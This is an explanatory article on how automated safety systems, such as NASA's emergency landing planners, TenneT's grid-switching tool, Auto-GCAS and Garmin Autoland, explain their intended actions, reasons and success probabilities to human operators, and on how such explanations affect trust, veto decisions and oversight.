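# Explaining automated protective actions to operators: stated intent, reasons and success probabilities

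## What an operator needs to know about an automated protective action

Besides raising an alarm, many safety systems work out a corrective action and propose it or carry it out. For example, a system might reroute an aircraft that cannot land where it planned to, redirect power around a failing line, or stop a robot that has come too close to a person. An *intervention plan* is the action or sequence of actions that such a system proposes or takes to prevent or limit harm. The *operator* is the person who supervises the system and can accept the plan, change it, veto it or follow it up. The operator stays responsible for the result, but may have little time to judge a plan that the system computed from more data than a person could read. To judge the plan, the operator needs at least some idea of what it is for, why the system selected it over the alternatives, and how likely it is to work.

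NASA built two systems of this kind for pilots who have to land somewhere other than planned. Researchers tested the systems' recommendations on airline pilots, with and without reasons and odds, which makes the systems a good running example.

### From a ranked list to a stated risk

The earlier system, the Emergency Landing Planner, ran in the cockpit and served aircraft with damage or failed controls. *The Emergency Landing Planner Experiment*, by Meuleau, Neukom and colleagues, describes how it worked. The program placed about 1,000 points in the airspace between the aircraft and the runways within range, estimated the chance of success for each link between neighbouring points, and searched this network for the best routes and landing sites. The estimates accounted for how much control the crew still had, the weather along the way, the danger to people living under the approach path,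 and each runway's length, condition, cloud ceiling, visibility, wind and emergency facilities. The program produced a ranked list in less than six seconds.

Pilots saw five options per page on a small screen without colour, lowest risk first, each with the runway's length, distance and bearing. Two-letter codes marked the main risks, such as CE for a cloud ceiling close to the minimum for that approach. Pilots could see how the runways ranked and what kinds of risk each carried, but not how much riskier one was than another.

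In 2010 Meuleau and colleagues put five crews of professional airline pilots into a full-motion simulator, damaged the simulated aircraft a few minutes into cruise flight, and watched where the crews tried to land. Many pilots preferred a long runway in bad weather to a shorter one in good weather. The clearest example was Colorado Springs, which has a 13,000-foot runway but which the planner ranked low because visibility was down to one mile in blowing snow, with a strong crosswind. Several crews went there anyway, and almost all of them lost control during the approach or landing and crashed fatally. The top-ranked runway was only 7,000 feet long but had good visibility and a strong headwind straight down it, and crews that chose it generally managed to land.

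Five crews is a small sample, and Meuleau and colleagues call many of their results anecdotal. They also do not break down the Colorado Springs choices by the aid each crew was using. One of the three aids only grouped nearby airports by runway length, which may have encouraged crews to choose long runways.

The observation has suggested two remedies. Meuleau and colleagues concluded that training should teach pilots to favour wind and weather over runway length in an emergency. Ho, Koltai and Johnson (2014), in *An Experimental Study of the Effect of Transparency on Pilot Trust*, suggested that the display should show the risk, since pilots might not have picked such runways had they known how high it was. This was a conjecture, because the crews had never seen the number, but it is why later versions of the display showed a percentage.

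### Three forms of one recommendation

Ho and colleagues turned the planner's output into slides and gave 12 commercial pilots diversion problems around Denver, this time with undamaged aircraft. Sadler, Battiste and colleagues, in *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, then carried the design over to the planner's successor, the Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner. The successor uses the earlier algorithm but runs at a ground station, where one operator looks after several aircraft at once. NASA developed it while studying how airliners might fly with smaller crews. Twelve airline pilots played the ground operator and had to find landing sites for six aircraft in each scenario. The recommendation reached them in one of three forms:

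- **Baseline:** the recommended airport and runway, with the runway's length, the type of approach and the distance.
- **Value:** the same, plus a statement that the pilot had, for example, "a 55% chance" of completing the approach and landing under current conditions.
- **Logic:** all of that, plus reasons for each phase of the flight (en route, approach and landing).

In the slides that Ho and colleagues used, the reasons were a grade for each phase, from excellent to unacceptable, and a sentence explaining the grade. For example, a runway might be unacceptable because "the landing crosswind is too high for a safe landing". Pilots could look up the weather reports and runway data with every form, so the forms differed only in how much of the planner's own evaluation they contained. Every form that gave the reasons also gave the percentage.

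That percentage is the chance of landing on the first attempt, and it is easy to misread. *Shaping Trust Through Transparent Design* (Lyons, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) points out that a 55% chance of success leaves a 45% chance of a go-around, in which the pilot breaks off the landing and has to try again, not a 45% chance of a crash. The percentage therefore measures the risk of a milder failure than the one at Colorado Springs, where crews of damaged aircraft lost control. To deter that choice, a display would also need to show the chance of surviving the landing.

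### The best plan may still be likely to fail

A *success probability* is the system's estimate of the chance that a plan reaches a stated outcome. Two other quantities look similar on a screen. *Confidence* is the system's estimate of the chance that its advice is correct, and *reliability* is the share of the system's past or expected advice that is correct.

Suppose an aircraft has three runways in range, and the planner estimates a 45%, 38% and 30% chance of landing on the first attempt. It recommends the first runway, so the plan's success probability is 45%. If the weather data are good, the system's confidence that this runway is the best of the three might still be 90%. If 170 of its last 200 recommendations were the best choice available, its reliability is 85%. NASA's messages included a success probability but no confidence, so a pilot could easily have mistaken a figure like 45%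 for the chance that the advice was right.

These figures are invented, but Sadler and colleagues built the same situation into each of their scenarios. For three of the six aircraft, the best diversion the planner could find had a probability of success between 0.4 and 0.65. At 0.4, a pilot who followed the planner's best advice would fail to land on the first try more often than not. Rejecting such a plan because of its low probability helps only if a better plan exists, and the planner had found none.

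The colour scheme in Ho and colleagues' slides can hide the fact that a poorly graded plan is the best one available. It graded success probabilities of 41% to 55% as poor, in orange, and those of 40% or less as unacceptable, in red. These grades rate each plan on its own, so an orange label on the best of several bad options looks like advice to go elsewhere. An operator deciding whether to do so needs the figures for the other runways, which the ground planner supplied on request.

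Advice is correct if the plan was the best available given what the operator and the system could have known at the time, so the outcome of a single case cannot settle whether it was correct. If a pilot follows advice to take a runway with a stated 45% chance of success over one with 30%, the advice was good even if the pilot has to go around. A pilot who insists on the 30% runway and lands was lucky. Whether the 45% is itself reliable depends on *probability calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated system gives each plan in a group an 80% chance of success, about 80% of them succeed.

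### Purpose and reasons

A plan that is likely to succeed can still be the wrong one if it serves the wrong purpose. One of Ho and colleagues' scenarios involved a medical emergency on a flight from Denver to San Francisco. The version of the planner they tested rated diversion airports by the risk of flying there and landing. It did not consider the passengers' condition or the airports' facilities, so the pilots had to weigh the patient's needs themselves.

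A later version of the ground planner closed part of this gap. In *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task*, Brandt, Lachter and colleagues had four dispatchers and two pilots use the planner, which they started by choosing the type of event. Choosing "medical emergency" put extra weight on flying time and on the distance to medical facilities, and the display listed the factors and weights behind the ranking. In the paper's example, the planner ranked Cheyenne first although Denver was closer, because Cheyenne had a trauma centre three nautical miles from its airport and Denver's was further from the runway. Operators who disagreed with the weights could change them and run the planner again. One participant remarked that no dispatcher would be comfortable making such a decision without knowing why. The remark is good evidence that dispatchers want reasons, but it doesn't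 show that reasons improve their decisions.

The Cheyenne display amounts to an *intent explanation*, which states what the plan should achieve or prevent (here, getting the patient into trauma care quickly) and why the system chose this plan for that purpose. It is also a *contrastive explanation* because it gives the reason for choosing Cheyenne over a named alternative, Denver. It is a *faithful explanation* if it reports the considerations that actually determined the plan, so that changing the displayed weights could change the ranking.

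A model from the US Army Research Laboratory sorts information of this kind into three levels. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, took as their pattern an older theory of situation awareness, which divides a person's grasp of a changing situation into perceiving its elements, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what comes next. They apply the same division to what an operator should learn about an "agent", their word for the automated system:

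| Level | The operator's question | Information | In NASA's ground planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is it doing or attempting? | Current state, goals, intentions, proposed actions | The traffic map and list of aircraft |
| 2 | Why? | Reasoning, and the constraints behind the plan | The reasons for each phase of flight |
| 3 | What should I expect next? | Predicted consequences, likelihood of success or failure, uncertainty | The percentage for the first landing attempt |

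The last column follows Sadler and colleagues, who matched their own displays to the model. In such experiments, *transparency* is the amount of information a display gives about a system's goals, reasons and expected outcomes.

Chen and colleagues did not intend the numbering to imply a fixed sequence. An operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome, which is roughly what the Value message provided. Sadler and colleagues add that reasons can do harm if reading them delays the decision too long. However, *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), an update of the model, gives a case where the operator needs the reasons because a percentage alone would not reveal the agent's mistake. The agent indicates that its plan rests on three constraints. The operator, who has intelligence reports that the agent lacks,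 sees that one of them no longer matters and tells the agent to drop it.

Researchers disagree about where intent ends and reasons begin. Chen and colleagues put goals and intentions on the first level and reasoning on the second. Lyons and colleagues use "intent" for the overall purpose of a technology and how well that purpose fits what people expect of it, and they put the rationale for a particular recommendation under a separate "analytic" heading. A pilot could therefore understand the planner's intent, in their sense, without knowing why it ranked Cheyenne first. Someone deciding about a single plan needs to know both its aim and the reasons for choosing it, so "intent explanation" is best used for the two together and "reasons" for the second alone. A display can include an intent explanation without a success probability, or the reverse.

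### Trust that fits the case

Researchers often judge these displays by asking operators how much they trust the system. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, treat trust as one of the attitudes that may lead people to misuse automation or not use it. Sadler and colleagues take from them the standard of calibration, which means that trust should match what the system can do. Too much trust leads operators to accept wrong advice (*over-reliance*), and too little leads them to reject correct advice (*under-reliance*).

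Trust is a feeling, however, and the operator has to accept or reject a plan. It is therefore more useful to define *trust calibration* as the match between how much the operator relies on the system and how much the system deserves reliance in the case at hand. This match is described by the *hit rate*, which is the share of correct advice that the operator accepts, and the *correct rejection rate*, which is the share of wrong advice that the operator rejects. Chen and colleagues borrow these terms from signal detection theory, the study of how people pick out a signal from noise.

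Suppose a system gives 100 recommendations, 80 right and 20 wrong. Five operators might handle them as follows (these numbers are also invented).

| How the operator decides | Right advice accepted, of 80 | Wrong advice rejected, of 20 | Good decisions, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts four in five at random | 64 | 4 | 68 |
| Doubts much of the advice | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Doubts little of it | 76 | 2 | 78 |
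| Accepts everything | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Tells good advice from bad | 76 | 14 | 90 |

The operator who accepts the system's actions at random does worst of all, even though this operator accepts them exactly as often as the system is right. Matching the two rates is of little use if the operator accepts the wrong actions.

A persuasive display might turn the operator who doubts much into the one who doubts little. Trust would rise, and so would the number of good decisions, from 70 to 78. But the correct rejection rate would fall from 50% to 10%, so 18 of the 20 bad plans would go through instead of 10. Where a bad plan can kill people and a needless rejection wastes a few minutes, the harm outweighs the gain. The operator would also do slightly worse than someone who accepted every plan, which would produce 80 good decisions. Only the last operator in the table has better-calibrated trust,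 with a hit rate of 95% and a correct rejection rate of 70%.

Chen and colleagues say they do not expect trust to rise with transparency. If more information reveals that a system is unreliable, the operator ought to trust it less. Pilots in both NASA experiments reported the most trust when they had the reasons, but that result alone does not show whether they relied on the planner more wisely.

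Chen and colleagues also list an outcome that the two rates can hide, in which an operator rightly rejects a bad plan but replaces it with another bad one. They class this as an error and reserve "correct rejection" for cases where the operator's own adjustment is sound. When a pilot rejects the wrong runway, for example, anyone measuring rejections needs to record which runway the pilot took instead.

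## Choosing what to explain, and when, by the choice the operator still has

What operators need to know about a plan depends on what they can still do about it. The pilots in NASA's experiments could turn down a runway and take another, but many operators have less choice. Under *recommendation*, the system proposes a plan and nothing happens until the operator decides. Under *action subject to veto*, the system goes ahead unless the operator stops it. Under *immediate action*, the system acts before anyone could respond, and the operator finds out afterwards.

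The difference matters most when the operator is busy. If they don't read a recommendation, a good plan may go unused. But an action subject to veto goes ahead if they don't read the notice, even when the plan is bad. The notice should therefore open with the facts most likely to make the operator object.

| Arrangement | What the operator needs to know | Time to read it | What to leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
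| Recommendation | What happens if nobody acts, and what each plan gains and costs | Usually minutes or hours, sometimes seconds | How the program searched for plans |
| Action subject to veto | What set the action off, what comes next and how to stop it | Only as long as the veto stays open | Alternatives that nobody could still carry out |
| Immediate action | Beforehand, when the system will act; afterwards, who has control and whether the action was necessary | None during the action, plenty afterwards | All reasons and probabilities during the action |

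*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) classifies systems by whether the AI assists a human who keeps full control, shares decisions with the human, or controls the process itself. This helps to allocate tasks but doesn't specify how long the operator has to think. A grid operator choosing tomorrow's plan and a pilot hearing a collision warning both keep full control, but the grid operator has an evening to decide and the pilot has a few seconds.

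### Comparing plans the evening before

TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, has to prevent congestion, where lines would carry more power than they safely can. Its operators can often relieve a line by changing how circuits connect inside substations, which reroutes the power. This costs far less than paying power stations to change their output, but the number of possible combinations is enormous. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes a program that searches them. The program's first version covered nine substations in a region where new solar parks had changed the flow of power.

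An intervention plan here is a schedule that fixes the layout of the grid for every time step of the next day. The program scores each schedule on five counts:

- the highest load on any line with all equipment working
- the highest load if any single element fails
- how often the layout changes
- how many couplers are open (a coupler joins two sections of a substation)
- how much switching each change requires

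A schedule that does well on load may do badly on switching, so no single schedule is best. The program draws many random sets of weights for the five counts. For each set, it uses a standard shortest-path method to find the schedules with the lowest weighted total over the day. It then groups similar schedules and keeps the best few from each group, which leaves about 20 to 30.

Operators see these plans in a table that lists each plan's highest load, number of substations to change and number of open couplers for each hour. Loads above the warning thresholds are marked in yellow and red. The table also includes the default plan, which keeps all couplers closed and which operators prefer whenever it is feasible. Viebahn and colleagues show a day on which the default plan would have left lines overloaded for many hours if a single element had failed, while an alternative removed the overload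 in all but one time step. Seeing the two plans together gives the operator a contrastive explanation without any text, and the operator can follow it without knowing the random weights.

Relatively simple plans often cut the load on congested lines by 10–20%, but understanding them was the harder problem. TenneT's operators could wait about an hour for results, but they have to understand an unfamiliar plan thoroughly before they apply it, so a new set every evening risked overloading them. The full search could also take too long. TenneT therefore began with a fixed shortlist. The program recalculates the loads for the listed plans every day, while developers revise the list less often, perhaps once a month, after going through new plans with the operators. Most of the explaining happens at this review, when there is time for it.

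*Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026) describes a method that loads, optimises and checks a congested grid in under 15 minutes. Planners at two European grid operators are testing it, but they will still need time to understand what it finds.

The way operators read the table suggests presenting evidence of the problem before the possible solutions. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, recorded three TenneT operators at work. They started with the default plan, found the congested hours, and opened the details to see which lines were in trouble and by how much. They then brought up the alternatives and checked them in the same way. Last, they looked at a drawing of the exact switching actions, though they sometimes skipped this step because they already knew the actions.

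All eight senior operators who use the tool worked through 11 set tasks. They averaged 90 out of 100 for task success and 69 for trust. Viebahn and colleagues argue that showing evidence for and against several plans reduces over-reliance and under-reliance. Their test cannot confirm this because it included no case in which the tool gave poor advice.

The table also omits the uncertainty in its loads, which is harder to defend. The loads depend on forecasts of sun, wind and demand, so a plan without a red cell is free of overloads only if the forecasts hold. An operator choosing between two such plans would want to know which one tolerates a larger forecast error. Leyli-abadi and colleagues list uncertainty estimates among the things the tool still needs.

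Airline pilots have almost no time to compare options when they get a recommendation from TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on airliners. TCAS tracks nearby aircraft and, when one comes dangerously close, speaks a command such as "Climb, climb". Pilots should respond within about five seconds. The command doesn't include the reason for climbing rather than descending, so pilots have to learn it in training. The systems on the two aircraft coordinate so that one crew climbs while the other descends, and a pilot who does the opposite of the command defeats that coordination. Over Überlingen in Germany in 2002, one crew followed a controller's order to descend although TCAS was telling them to climb. They hit a cargo jet whose crew was obeying a TCAS command to descend, and 71 people died.

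### Deciding whether to stop an action

An operator with a veto has to work out whether the system has missed something. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) uses the example of a car that parks itself. A driver who sees preschool children approaching can pause the manoeuvre without an explanation. The decision is harder when the car heads for the unprotected soil around a tree. The sensors may be unable to detect such ground, a camera may be dirty, or the software may have misread the data. Herrmann argues that the driver should know which, even though taking the wheel would save the tree in each case. Knowing the cause also helps the driver know what to expect next time.

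The wording of a car's announcements affected how safely people drove and how they felt in a driving-simulator experiment reported in *Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014). The car braked automatically to avoid obstacles, and a voice announced this just beforehand. Some drivers heard only how the car was acting ("The car is braking"), some only why ("Obstacle ahead"), and some both. Drivers who heard only "how" drove poorly. Those who heard only "why" drove better, and drivers preferred this message. Those who heard both drove most safely but had more negative feelings.

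Avetisyan, Ayoub and Zhou (2022), in *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving*, attribute the poor result of "how"-only messages to drivers trying to take back control without understanding why the car had braked. Drivers could already feel the braking, so the message told them little. "Obstacle ahead" gave them something to check against the road. But the car would give the same message in a false alarm, so it helps drivers reject needless braking only if they have time to look.

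The message can also come too late. Avetisyan and colleagues recommend explaining before an automated car acts, citing two University of Michigan studies (Haspiel and colleagues, 2018; Du and colleagues, 2019) in which explanations given beforehand produced more trust than those given afterwards. When the operator can veto an action, a better reason to explain it first is that an explanation given afterwards cannot inform the veto.

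In an online experiment, Avetisyan and colleagues showed 340 people videos of six unexpected driving situations. One group got no explanation. The others were told what the car had detected. Some of them were also told what this meant for the car's behaviour, and some of those were told what could happen next as well. Each version came either as text or as text with a voice. Trust and mental workload were both highest when the explanation covered what the car had detected and what this meant for its behaviour, but not what could happen next. The participants only watched videos and had nothing to veto, so the result concerns how people feel about a car's actions rather than how well they supervise it.

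Operators usually have more time at sea. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues examined the drawbacks of a longer explanation. In their 2024 experiment, 34 nautical navigators interpreted displays from an autonomous system that steers a ship clear of other vessels and shallow water. The 16 traffic situations were either simple or complex, and the displays had four levels of transparency, which varied how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

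More transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without adding to their mental workload, but they took longer to understand what the system had decided and planned when the display included its reasoning. Complex traffic reduced awareness, raised workload and lengthened comprehension time, but higher transparency cancelled its effect on the navigators' understanding of the system's reasoning. This made reasons most valuable in complex traffic, when a navigator may also have the least time to read them. Van de Merwe and colleagues therefore warn developers to take care when they apply the principle to time-critical systems.

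A designer can work out how much an operator has time to read. Suppose a system will act in ten seconds, and the operator needs two seconds to notice the message, three to decide and two to press the stop button. That leaves three seconds for reading, or about a dozen words at an ordinary reading speed. These numbers are invented, and a designer would have to measure the real ones with operators under realistic workload. Anything the operator would not have time to read belongs on a second screen, in training or in a report afterwards.

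### Acting before the pilot can

A fighter pilot diving at the ground may have no time to read an explanation. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, takes control of an aircraft that is about to crash, rolls its wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and hands control back. The US Air Force began fitting it to F-16s in 2014. Before then, according to Air Force Magazine, the F-16 had carried six different warning systems without any change in its accident rate. A warning cannot help an unconscious pilot, and warnings that came too early annoyed pilots, some of whom ignored them or switched them off.

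The designers of Auto-GCAS, an Air Force collision avoidance system, needed it to take control so late that no pilot would object. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes how they found that moment. Pilots flew towards terrain under various conditions and pulled up when they reached their own comfort limit. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. A programme manager told Air Force Magazine that pilots did not want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact. The designers set Auto-GCAS to act later than that, with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time left.

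The pilot can't read an explanation in that time, so the system gives a cue beforehand. Two chevrons on the head-up display, the transparent screen in front of the pilot, move towards each other as the danger grows, and an audible warning sounds. In an earlier test version, the chevrons typically appeared about five seconds before the pull-up. They show only when the system will act, because the reason is always the same. Training can explain the intent of a system with one purpose and one manoeuvre, but the planner that weighs a trauma centre against flying time has to explain each choice because its reasons change from case to case.

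Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots about what made them trust the system. The most important factor was that it avoided false alarms. The pilots also valued its reliability and the manoeuvre it used, which matched their training. They found the chevrons helped them anticipate a pull-up.

The same cue may also lead pilots to take greater risks, because they can use the chevrons to judge how close to the ground they can fly. The designers assumed that pilots would fly as they had before. Lyons and colleagues raised the possibility that they would not. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, then interviewed operational F-16 pilots during the first year of a field study and also found that the cue could change how they flew. Tests of such a cue should therefore measure how operators behave in normal use as well as in an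 emergency.

### When the operator turns out to be awake

Garmin's Autoland, which lands a small aircraft without human help, is meant mainly for cases where the pilot can no longer fly. It can start by itself or when a passenger presses a button. In its first real emergency, on 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet over Colorado. Daleo reports in *Garmin's Autoland Passes First Real-World Test* that the system took over automatically once the cabin altitude exceeded a safe level. The pilots, however, were conscious. They put on oxygen masks and, after some confusion, let the system continue because flying conditions were complex.

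Autoland announced an emergency landing over the radio and gave the runway, the airport and the time remaining, 19 minutes, according to BNT's *За първи път автопилот самостоятелно приземи самолет*, a Bulgarian news report. The controllers could not change the plan, but they needed this information to clear the runway and send help.

The automated messages also falsely indicated that the pilot was incapacitated. The pilots had lost contact with air traffic control, according to a federal statement quoted in ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system* (2025), so controllers had little else to go on. The trade site AVweb repeated the error in the headline *Garmin Autoland Safely Lands King Air After Pilot Incapacitation* and corrected it in a later article, *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision*. If the messages had instead reported the trigger, a loss of cabin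 pressure, they would have been true whatever the crew's condition.

When the pilots chose to leave Autoland engaged, its landing changed from an immediate action to one they could veto. SlashGear's *First Emergency 'Autoland'* reports that, according to the aircraft's operator, the pilots were ready to take back control if anything went wrong. They had about 19 minutes to supervise the landing and could use far more information than an unconscious pilot could. They would want to know what triggered the system, why it chose that airport, which conditions it cannot handle and how to disengage it. The system had selected the airport by distance and runway length, but given the Colorado Springs crashes in NASA's simulator, a pilot might well ask about the wind too. Designers of a system for incapacitated operators should therefore also prepare for an operator who can still act.

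### What an explanation is still good for afterwards

Once an action is over, the operator can no longer stop it but still has other decisions to make, the most urgent being when to resume control. A pilot regaining consciousness after an Auto-GCAS pull-up needs to know the aircraft's height and attitude and who is flying, and can learn the reason for the manoeuvre later. Research on cars that ask the driver to take over is consistent with this. In an experiment by Du and colleagues (2021), cited by Avetisyan and colleagues, drivers found the system easier to use and more useful when it told them what the car would do next, with or without the reason. In another experiment they cite, by Körber and colleagues (2018), telling drivers the cause of the request only after they had taken over improved their understanding without reducing their trust.

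Someone also has to judge whether the action was necessary, and after a successful rescue there is no crash to serve as the most obvious evidence. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes an F-16 student who lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 G. His instructor watched the jet dive and then recover, but could not tell whether the student or Auto-GCAS had pulled it up. They found out only after the flight, from the head-up display recording.

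Sometimes the pilot and the system both contribute to a recovery. According to Air Force Magazine, the first pilot Auto-GCAS saved was awake enough to pull back on the stick as well, and recovered faster than the system would have alone. To separate their contributions, and to tell a rescue from a needless pull-up, an investigator needs a record of the pilot's inputs, the system's commands, the predicted flight path, the terrain ahead and the time left when the system acted.

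The same record helps operators decide how much to rely on the system in future. F-16 pilots can switch Auto-GCAS off, so their opinion of it affects whether it can protect them. Many resisted it at first, but in AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot*, Mark Skoog of NASA describes a complete reversal of opinion within weeks of its introduction. Ho, Sadler and colleagues found that the lives it had saved strengthened pilots' trust, and that pilots tended to blame its faults on hardware. That explanation justified continued trust in the system's logic only if the hardware really was at fault, so a fault report has to rest on evidence about the cause.

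Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with 12 saves and 13 surviving pilots, but a pilot deciding whether to leave it on also needs to know how often it pulled up needlessly or failed to act. Shapiro gives better evidence about failures, reporting 1,670 automatic pull-ups in tests without one. A system that failed on average once in 500 attempts would have less than a 4% chance of completing that many without a failure. However, test flights cannot cover every condition that pilots meet in service.

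Autoland has been used in far fewer real emergencies. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports only the one activation in Colorado, although more than 2,500 aircraft carried the system by October 2026. A system that worked only half the time would still have a 50% chance of succeeding on its first attempt, so an owner deciding how far to rely on Autoland has to judge it mainly by its certification tests.

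## Producing reasons that match how the plan was chosen

Whether an operator should act on a stated reason depends mostly on where the system got it. Suppose a planner gave a runway a low score because it was short, but the pilot reads that the crosswind is too high. The pilot will look for a runway with less crosswind instead of a longer one.

An invented case makes the main methods easier to compare. A tank in a chemical plant is filling too fast, and the control system proposes shutting the inlet valve. That would almost certainly prevent an overflow, but it would also stop production. The alternative is to open a drain to a reserve tank, which is nearly full already. The system counts an overflow as 100 points of harm and a stoppage as 10, and multiplies each by its probability:

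| Plan | Chance of overflow | Chance of stoppage | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut the inlet valve | 2% | 100% | 2 + 10 = 12 |
| Open the drain | 12% | 30% | 12 + 3 = 15 |

Opening the drain can still end in a stoppage, because the system would have to shut the inlet valve later if the level kept rising. Shutting the valve now scores three points higher than opening the drain.

### Reporting the factor that lowered a score

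The method that takes the least work is to reuse numbers the planner has already computed. NASA's Emergency Landing Planner produced a risk figure for each phase of flight and for each factor within that phase. Ho and colleagues derived the reasons on their slides from these figures, so a high figure for wind became a sentence about crosswind.

In the tank example, the method attributes 12 of the drain plan's 15 points to the risk of an overflow. The explanation might read, "Opening the drain: poor. The reserve tank is nearly full, so the main tank may overflow." A strength of this method is that an engineer can trace the explanation to a number in the planner.

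However, the method works much better for rejected plans than for the chosen one. The largest penalty on shutting the valve is the 10 points for lost production, so the same procedure produces "Shutting the valve will stop production". The operator should know that, but it is a reason against the plan. To explain the choice, the system has to report where the alternatives did worse.

Naming a single factor can also mislead when the danger comes from a combination. NASA's planner accounted for interactions between risks when it computed the overall figure. Suppose a crosswind is manageable on a dry runway but dangerous on an icy one. A message that mentioned only the crosswind would be true, but it would lead the pilot to look for calmer wind when a dry runway would work just as well.

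Finally, the planner can only give reasons based on the factors it scored. In three of Ho and colleagues' six scenarios, the pilots had relevant information that the planner lacked. These included the medical emergency and a shattered windshield, which gave the crew reason to prefer an airport that could repair it. Favourable grades for the flight, approach and runway could easily look like a complete assessment. Listing the unscored factors beside the scored ones would show pilots what the assessment leaves out.

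### Naming the constraint that triggered a stop

Some systems act because a measurement has crossed a fixed limit, with no weighing of costs. Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue based Interactive Explanations for Safety Decisions in Human Robot Collaboration*, describe a robot that carries steel beams across a building site. At every step its safety controller checks the positions of the robot and the workers, and the state of the surroundings, against a set of limits. If the robot would breach one, the controller overrides the task. It then stores the situation, the action and the active constraints in one record, and the robot uses that record to answer three kinds of question:

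- **"Why did you stop?"** The program looks up the constraint that triggered the stop, such as a worker coming within 1.5 metres.
- **"Why didn't you continue lifting?"** It finds the limit that lifting would have breached.
- **"What if I step back?"** It builds a hypothetical situation with the worker further away and checks it against the same limits.

In one example, a forklift blocks the robot's view. The robot's confidence in what it can see falls to 0.52, below the required 0.6, so it slows down and gives poor visibility as the reason. The same check produces both the slowdown and the reason, so this kind of explanation is the easiest to keep faithful.

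When several constraints are active at once, the controller chooses its behaviour by a fixed order of priority, and an explanation that names only one constraint can mislead. If a worker is too close and visibility is also too low, a message that mentions only the distance may lead the worker to step back and expect the robot to restart. The message should therefore list every constraint that would keep the robot stopped on its own.

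The record also depends on the accuracy of the sensors. If dust on a camera caused the low reading, "visibility is too low" correctly explains the decision even though the site is clear. Limits can change with the robot's mode, too. In Xu and colleagues' main example, the robot offers to let a worker guide it past the forklift if the worker stays within one metre, which is inside the 1.5-metre zone that would otherwise stop it. They do not explain how the two rules fit together, which a worker would need to know. So far they have demonstrated the idea with a simple rule-based prototype and a simulated exchange, and have not tested it on users.

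### Adding the cause to the failure

"The forklift is blocking my view" makes the remedy fairly obvious to a worker, whereas "Visibility is too low" may leave them wondering what to do. *Explainable AI for System Failures* (Das, Banerjee and Chernova, 2020) reports an experiment with 45 people that supports including this kind of detail. Each participant watched 12 videos of a simulated household robot failing to fetch objects such as a milk carton or a cup. After each video, they had to identify the failed action and choose a fix.

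One group got no explanation. A second was told which action had failed, for example "Could not move its arm to the desired object". A third got the same sentence with the cause added, "because the desired object is too far away". Both kinds of explanation helped people identify the failed action and choose a remedy, but people who were also told the cause chose significantly better remedies than people told only which action had failed.

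The two groups with explanations were about equally confident that they had identified the failed action. Only the group that was told the cause found it easier to work out a solution than the group without explanations did. This makes sense, because the same failed action can need different remedies depending on the cause. If an arm can't reach a cup, moving the robot closer helps when the cup is too far away but not when other objects crowd it.

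The experimenters wrote these explanations, so participants never saw a wrong one. Das and colleagues then trained a neural network to produce the sentences from the robot's state, and it chose the right one 89.7% of the time. Its errors with objects stayed within one type of failure. For example, it might label a hidden object as absent, but stating the cause was useful because it made such distinctions. When the robot's motors malfunctioned, the network produced a description of normal navigation in 19.6% of cases. The benefit found with scripted explanations would probably be smaller with generated ones.

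### Re-planning with the operator's alternative

Operators who question a plan often have an alternative in mind. For *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), Krarup, Krivic and colleagues showed 15 people plans for three tasks and collected 168 questions. Of these, 89.9% were contrastive, meaning that the person asked why the plan contained a particular decision instead of another. People most often asked why the plan included an action at all (75 questions). *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026), a review, reports that several studies have found the same preference for contrastive questions.

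Krarup and colleagues answer such a question by making the planner try the alternative:

1. The program turns the question into a constraint, such as "the plan must open the drain".
2. It adds the constraint to the planner's model of the task and runs the same planner again.
3. It checks that the new plan is also valid in the original model.
4. It shows the two plans side by side, with their costs and the differences highlighted.

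The user can then add another constraint and repeat the process. In their running example, two warehouse robots called Tom and Jerry deliver pallets, and the plan takes about 20 minutes. A user asks why Tom prepares a shelf eight minutes into the plan rather than at least eight minutes later. With that delay, Tom stands in Jerry's way and the delivery finishes 7.5 minutes late, a conflict that no score for the original plan would have revealed.

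In the tank example, the operator asks why the system wants to shut the valve instead of opening the drain. The system makes a new plan that must include opening the drain, then reports, "Opening the drain would cut the chance of a stoppage from 100% to 30%, but raise the chance of an overflow from 2% to 12%." This answer includes the rejected plan's advantage, which the sentence about the reserve tank left out. An operator who knows that a stoppage would be unusually expensive today has grounds to overrule the system.

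Running the planner again takes time. Krarup and colleagues tested 840 constrained problems using randomly generated questions. The median extra planning time was under four seconds for each original problem, but the planner failed to solve 86 of the constrained versions within the limit, usually three minutes. Such delays would suit a grid operator preparing tomorrow's schedule, but not someone with ten seconds to stop an action.

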